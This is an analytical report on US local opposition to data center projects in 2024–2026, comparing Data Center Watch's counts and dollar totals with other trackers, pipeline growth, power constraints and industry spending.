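Data Center Watch's project counts support the claim that opposition was accelerating better than its dollar totals. The number of projects that ran into trouble roughly tripled, from 15 in 2024 to 48 in 2025, and another 120 did in the first half of 2026. The dollar totals rose, fell and rose again, partly because a few very large projects dominate them. Developers were also proposing far more data centers, so some increase in the project counts was likely even if residents were no more hostile than before.

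### A few very large projects

Two projects may account for a third of the $98 billion total for the second quarter of 2025: Project Sail, a $17 billion campus in Georgia that Coweta County's moratorium held up from May, and Applied Digital's $16 billion campus in South Dakota. Both are probably in the total, because Data Center Watch mentions a suspended project in South Dakota and names Georgia as a state where residents were changing the approval process. But it has not published a free list of the 20 projects, so this is an inference.

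The first report was even more lopsided, since the Prince William project alone made up 39% of its $64 billion.

Removing these three projects hardly changes the comparison between the two reports. Without the Prince William project, the first report's total falls to $39.3 billion, or about $3.6 billion a month over eleven months. Without the Georgia and South Dakota campuses, the second-quarter total falls to $65 billion, or about $21.7 billion a month, which is still six times the first report's monthly figure.

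Comparisons within 2025 are more sensitive to how a single project is dated. If Data Center Watch had dated Project Sail's delay to July instead of May, the second-quarter total would drop to $81 billion and the total for the rest of the year would rise from $54–58 billion to $71–75 billion. Most of the apparent decline after June would disappear.

A project in a long fight could also enter the totals twice, first as delayed and later as blocked. Data Center Watch's free pages do not explain how it handles this. The most important possible case is the Prince William project, which was not among those blocked in the second quarter of 2025, because its $24.7 billion value exceeds their combined $24.2 billion. A Virginia appeals court ruled against it in March 2026. If Data Center Watch then counted it again as blocked, it makes up 19% of the $130 billion reported for that quarter. There is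 no confirmed case of double counting, but nobody outside Data Center Watch can rule it out.

### More proposals to oppose

The US pipeline of publicly disclosed data center projects grew from 93 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 241 gigawatts a year later, according to figures from the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie reported by the American Public Power Association (2026). If residents consistently stopped 10% of proposals, an increase from 100 proposals to 260 would raise the number stopped from 10 to 26, a 160% increase, without residents becoming any more effective.

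The pipeline grew about 2.6 times during 2025, while Data Center Watch's annual project count grew 3.2 times and the dollar value of those projects grew about 2.4 times. On these figures, opposition may have affected a larger share of projects in 2025 than in 2024, but probably not a larger share of planned investment.

This comparison is rough because Wood Mackenzie measures electrical capacity, not the number of proposals, and a few huge, speculative projects from new developers make up much of that capacity. Only a third of the 241 gigawatts was under active development.

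There is better evidence from the second half of the year that opposition was growing faster than the industry's plans. Wood Mackenzie counted 25 gigawatts added to the pipeline in the fourth quarter, half as much as in the third. If both figures are net of withdrawals, the pipeline grew by about 45% between June and December. The number of known opposition groups more than doubled over the same six months, although Data Center Watch may also have been searching more widely.

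Vila told S&P Global that as long as data center construction keeps growing, "it's likely that the opposition is going to grow along with it". Data Center Watch connects the spread of opposition in the second quarter to growing media attention. More coverage would also have made local fights easier for its staff to find, since they rely partly on local news.

Data Center Watch's tools may also have affected its counts. According to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025), human analysts and large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, produced the first report. Such tools make it easier to search thousands of local documents, so later counts may include small disputes that the staff would have missed in 2024.

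The most useful figure would be the share of all proposals that residents contest, measured the same way each year. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) cites data from Heatmap's research service, Heatmap Pro, showing that at least 99 of 770 planned data centers, or about 13%, faced local opposition. Heatmap's review suggests that about 40% of projects with sustained opposition are eventually cancelled. Without an equivalent figure for 2024, it is unclear whether the 13% was an increase.

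### Power, equipment and money

Many data centers run late even without local opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open worldwide in 2025 were late, according to the data firm Sightline Climate. This is a very rough base rate to compare with the two-thirds of protested US projects that Data Center Watch counted as blocked or delayed in the second quarter. Opposition may not explain the whole gap, because Sightline's projects were close to opening, while many of the protested ones still needed permits.

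Electricity seems to be the bigger obstacle once construction is under way. Capacity under construction in North America fell nearly 6% year over year in the second half of 2025, the first sign of a slowdown in six years, according to the real estate firm CBRE. Construction Dive (2026) quotes CBRE's research director, Gordon Dolven, as saying that "power and electrical equipment is still the main driver of construction delays". A site that needs a new transmission line or power plant can fall far behind schedule. The credit rating agency Moody's considered semiconductor shortages a more acute near-term constraint than local opposition, according to Fortune.

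Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that most cancellations involve projects that never had much chance, announced by developers who lack financing, a grid connection or equipment orders. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers through permits and satellite images. Over six months, the firm's forecast of how much capacity the largest technology companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%.

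SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, so it has a reason to dismiss other people's numbers. Its argument still casts serious doubt on the dollar totals, because Data Center Watch counts a speculative $10 billion campus the same as a $10 billion campus with a tenant and a power supply. Knuhtsen and colleagues also say that developers increasingly withdraw before a vote they expect to lose and move to a friendlier place, much as Tract did in Arizona.

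They go too far in treating nearly all blocked projects as speculative. Their examples include Compass's withdrawal from Prince William County, where two established developers had initially won a rezoning. They also say that moratoria are mostly passed in places that do not matter to the industry, but Coweta County's moratorium delayed Project Sail.

Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle in New Mexico, shows how hard it can be to name a single cause for a delay. It was due to start operating in late 2026. Its developers planned two gas-fired power systems just under the pollution threshold for stricter permits. State regulators ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments. Oracle switched to fuel cells, but these still needed a new gas pipeline, and the state refused to let the pipeline cross public land. SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029. Organized opposition slowed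 each step, but the project might have been late even without it.

### What other trackers found

Heatmap, Industrial Info Resources and Relae also publish counts. Industrial Info is the market research company that publishes Egan's articles, and Relae is a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) summarizes Relae's latest figures.

| Tracker | What it counts | 2025 figure | 2026 figure |
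|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Cancellations due to local opposition | 25 projects, up from 6 in 2024 | More than $260 billion by early October |
| Industrial Info | Cancelled or delayed projects with construction planned for 2025–2027 | 112 projects worth about $58 billion, as of December | 186 projects worth $97.7 billion, as of April |
| Relae | Cancellations due to community opposition | 7 projects in the third quarter | 16 projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter |

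Heatmap counted 25 cancellations, fairly close to Vila's 31 for the same year. The difference could easily come from different judgments about when a project counts as cancelled or why its developer gave up. Heatmap's count grew about fourfold while the pipeline grew 2.6-fold, although the count started from only six projects.

Of the 25 cancellations Heatmap counted, 21 came in the second half of 2025, even though Data Center Watch's dollar total was falling then. Many projects that were delayed in the spring may have been canceled in the fall. The timing of the cancellations is the best support for Data Center Watch's claim that the second half was a turning point.

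Industrial Info's total is harder to reconcile, because it includes more than twice as many projects as Data Center Watch's 2025 count but little more than a third of the money. The higher project count makes sense, because Egan lists financing, land, equipment, water rights and labor, as well as local permits, among the reasons a project may drop out. In his closing summary, Egan attributes all 112 to local opposition, but nothing in his description of the count supports that.

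The low dollar value probably comes from how Industrial Info treats the largest campuses. In April 2026, Egan reported that Arizona had the highest value of cancelled or delayed projects, at $15.7 billion, followed by Virginia at $13.8 billion. Prince William alone would exceed Virginia's total, and Project Sail or Applied Digital's campus would have put its state ahead of Arizona. Industrial Info must therefore have left out all three or counted only part of their value, perhaps the phases due to start by 2027, unless it considered some of them active again.

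Unlike Data Center Watch, Industrial Info counts the projects that were going ahead. In December 2025 it was tracking about 1,697 active projects worth slightly over $1 trillion. The cancelled and delayed projects made up about 6% of all the projects, active ones included, and 5% of their total value.

Relae's figures extend the comparison to the third quarter of 2026, when cancellations were more than double those of the same quarter in 2025. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects cancelled that quarter, seven through formal denials and four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. In Data Center Watch's first report, four of the six blocked projects had been withdrawn. These numbers are small, but they fit the account of local governments becoming more willing to reject projects.

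But 16 was not a record. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) had counted more than 20 cancellations in the first few months of the year. (Relae's $64 billion for the third quarter happens to match the total in Data Center Watch's first report. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which is presumably a slip for $271 billion.)

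Heatmap's 2026 figure is the highest. *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations, whereas Data Center Watch's total of about $198 billion for the first half of 2026 also includes delays. Heatmap's figure covers about three more months and draws on public records and financial information, which may have supplied values that developers never announced.

### What happened in 2026

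Data Center Watch reported a much larger wave of disputes in the first quarter of 2026, followed by a drop.

| Period | Projects | Disclosed value | Average per project | Known groups at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report, to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | $4.0 billion | 142 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion | 188 |
| Rest of 2025 | 28 | $54–58 billion | $1.9–2.1 billion | 396 |
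| All of 2025 | 48 | $152–156 billion | $3.2–3.3 billion | 396 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion | 833 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion | 843 |

(The averages divide by all projects, including those with no disclosed value. Without the three such projects in the first report, its average is $4.9 billion.)

Data Center Watch described the first quarter of 2026 as "roughly matching the scale of all of 2025", although the quarter had 56% more projects than all of 2025 and involved about 15% less money. The quarter was also unusually busy for state politics, with more than 300 data center bills filed in six weeks.

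Comparing the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 is fairer because they cover the same part of the year. The number of blocked or delayed projects rose from 20 to 45, but their total value fell from $98 billion to $68 billion, so the average project was worth less than a third as much.

Data centers in general were getting more expensive. The average project starting construction cost $1.06 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to ConstructConnect's *Data Center Report* (2026). It is therefore more likely that opposition had spread to smaller proposals, or that Data Center Watch had become better at finding them, than that data centers had become cheaper. More projects without a disclosed value would also pull the average down. The free material does not show which of these mattered most, and only the first would mean that opposition had spread.

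The number of groups followed a similar path, more than doubling in the first quarter of 2026 and then rising by only ten in the second. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) quotes Vila saying that "new groups continue to emerge", so some existing groups may have dissolved or dropped off the list. Hawaii was the only state without a group, so there was little room left to spread geographically.

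Petition signatures kept growing but became very concentrated. One petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter, over a third of all those Data Center Watch counted on Change.org.

"Accelerating" was therefore a reasonable description of the project counts up to March 2026. It does not fit the following quarter, when the number of affected projects fell by 40%, though it was still more than double the number a year earlier. Relae's cancellations also seem to have stayed below their early-2026 peak. A third-quarter report from Data Center Watch would help show whether opposition had leveled off, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The wait is not unusual, since its newsletter announced the previous report almost three months after the quarter ended.

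### How the totals compare with industry spending

In May 2026, Moody's raised its forecast for capital spending by six large US data center operators, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, to $785 billion for 2026 and nearly $1 trillion for 2027. Fortune puts the value of blocked projects at 8% to 20% of a year's spending. It does not show the calculation, but it probably divided Data Center Watch's totals for earlier periods, $64 billion and $156 billion, by the $785 billion forecast for 2026, which gives 8% and 20%. Those totals include delayed projects as well as blocked ones.

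By the same method, the $198 billion for the first half of 2026 would be about 25% of the year's spending. These percentages don't measure lost investment, because a campus's disclosed value may cover a decade of construction, while Moody's figure covers one year and includes computer chips and facilities in other countries. In addition, many of the affected projects belong to developers outside the six companies.

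Construction figures show little sign of a national slowdown. ConstructConnect counted $84.1 billion in data center construction starts in 2026 through September, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. CBRE's figures had also recovered from their dip in late 2025. *CBRE: Record Data Center Construction Fails to Ease Capacity Crunch* (Vincent, 2026) reports record construction in the first half of 2026, when Data Center Watch counted 120 blocked or delayed projects. It adds that local approvals had become a constraint alongside power. However, construction figures lag behind local decisions, because a project that loses a rezoning vote today might not have broken ground for another year or two.

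Delays could also cost the industry more than the delayed projects' share of spending suggests. According to Fortune, the three largest operators have signed $379 billion in leases that have not yet begun, and these depend on particular sites opening on time.
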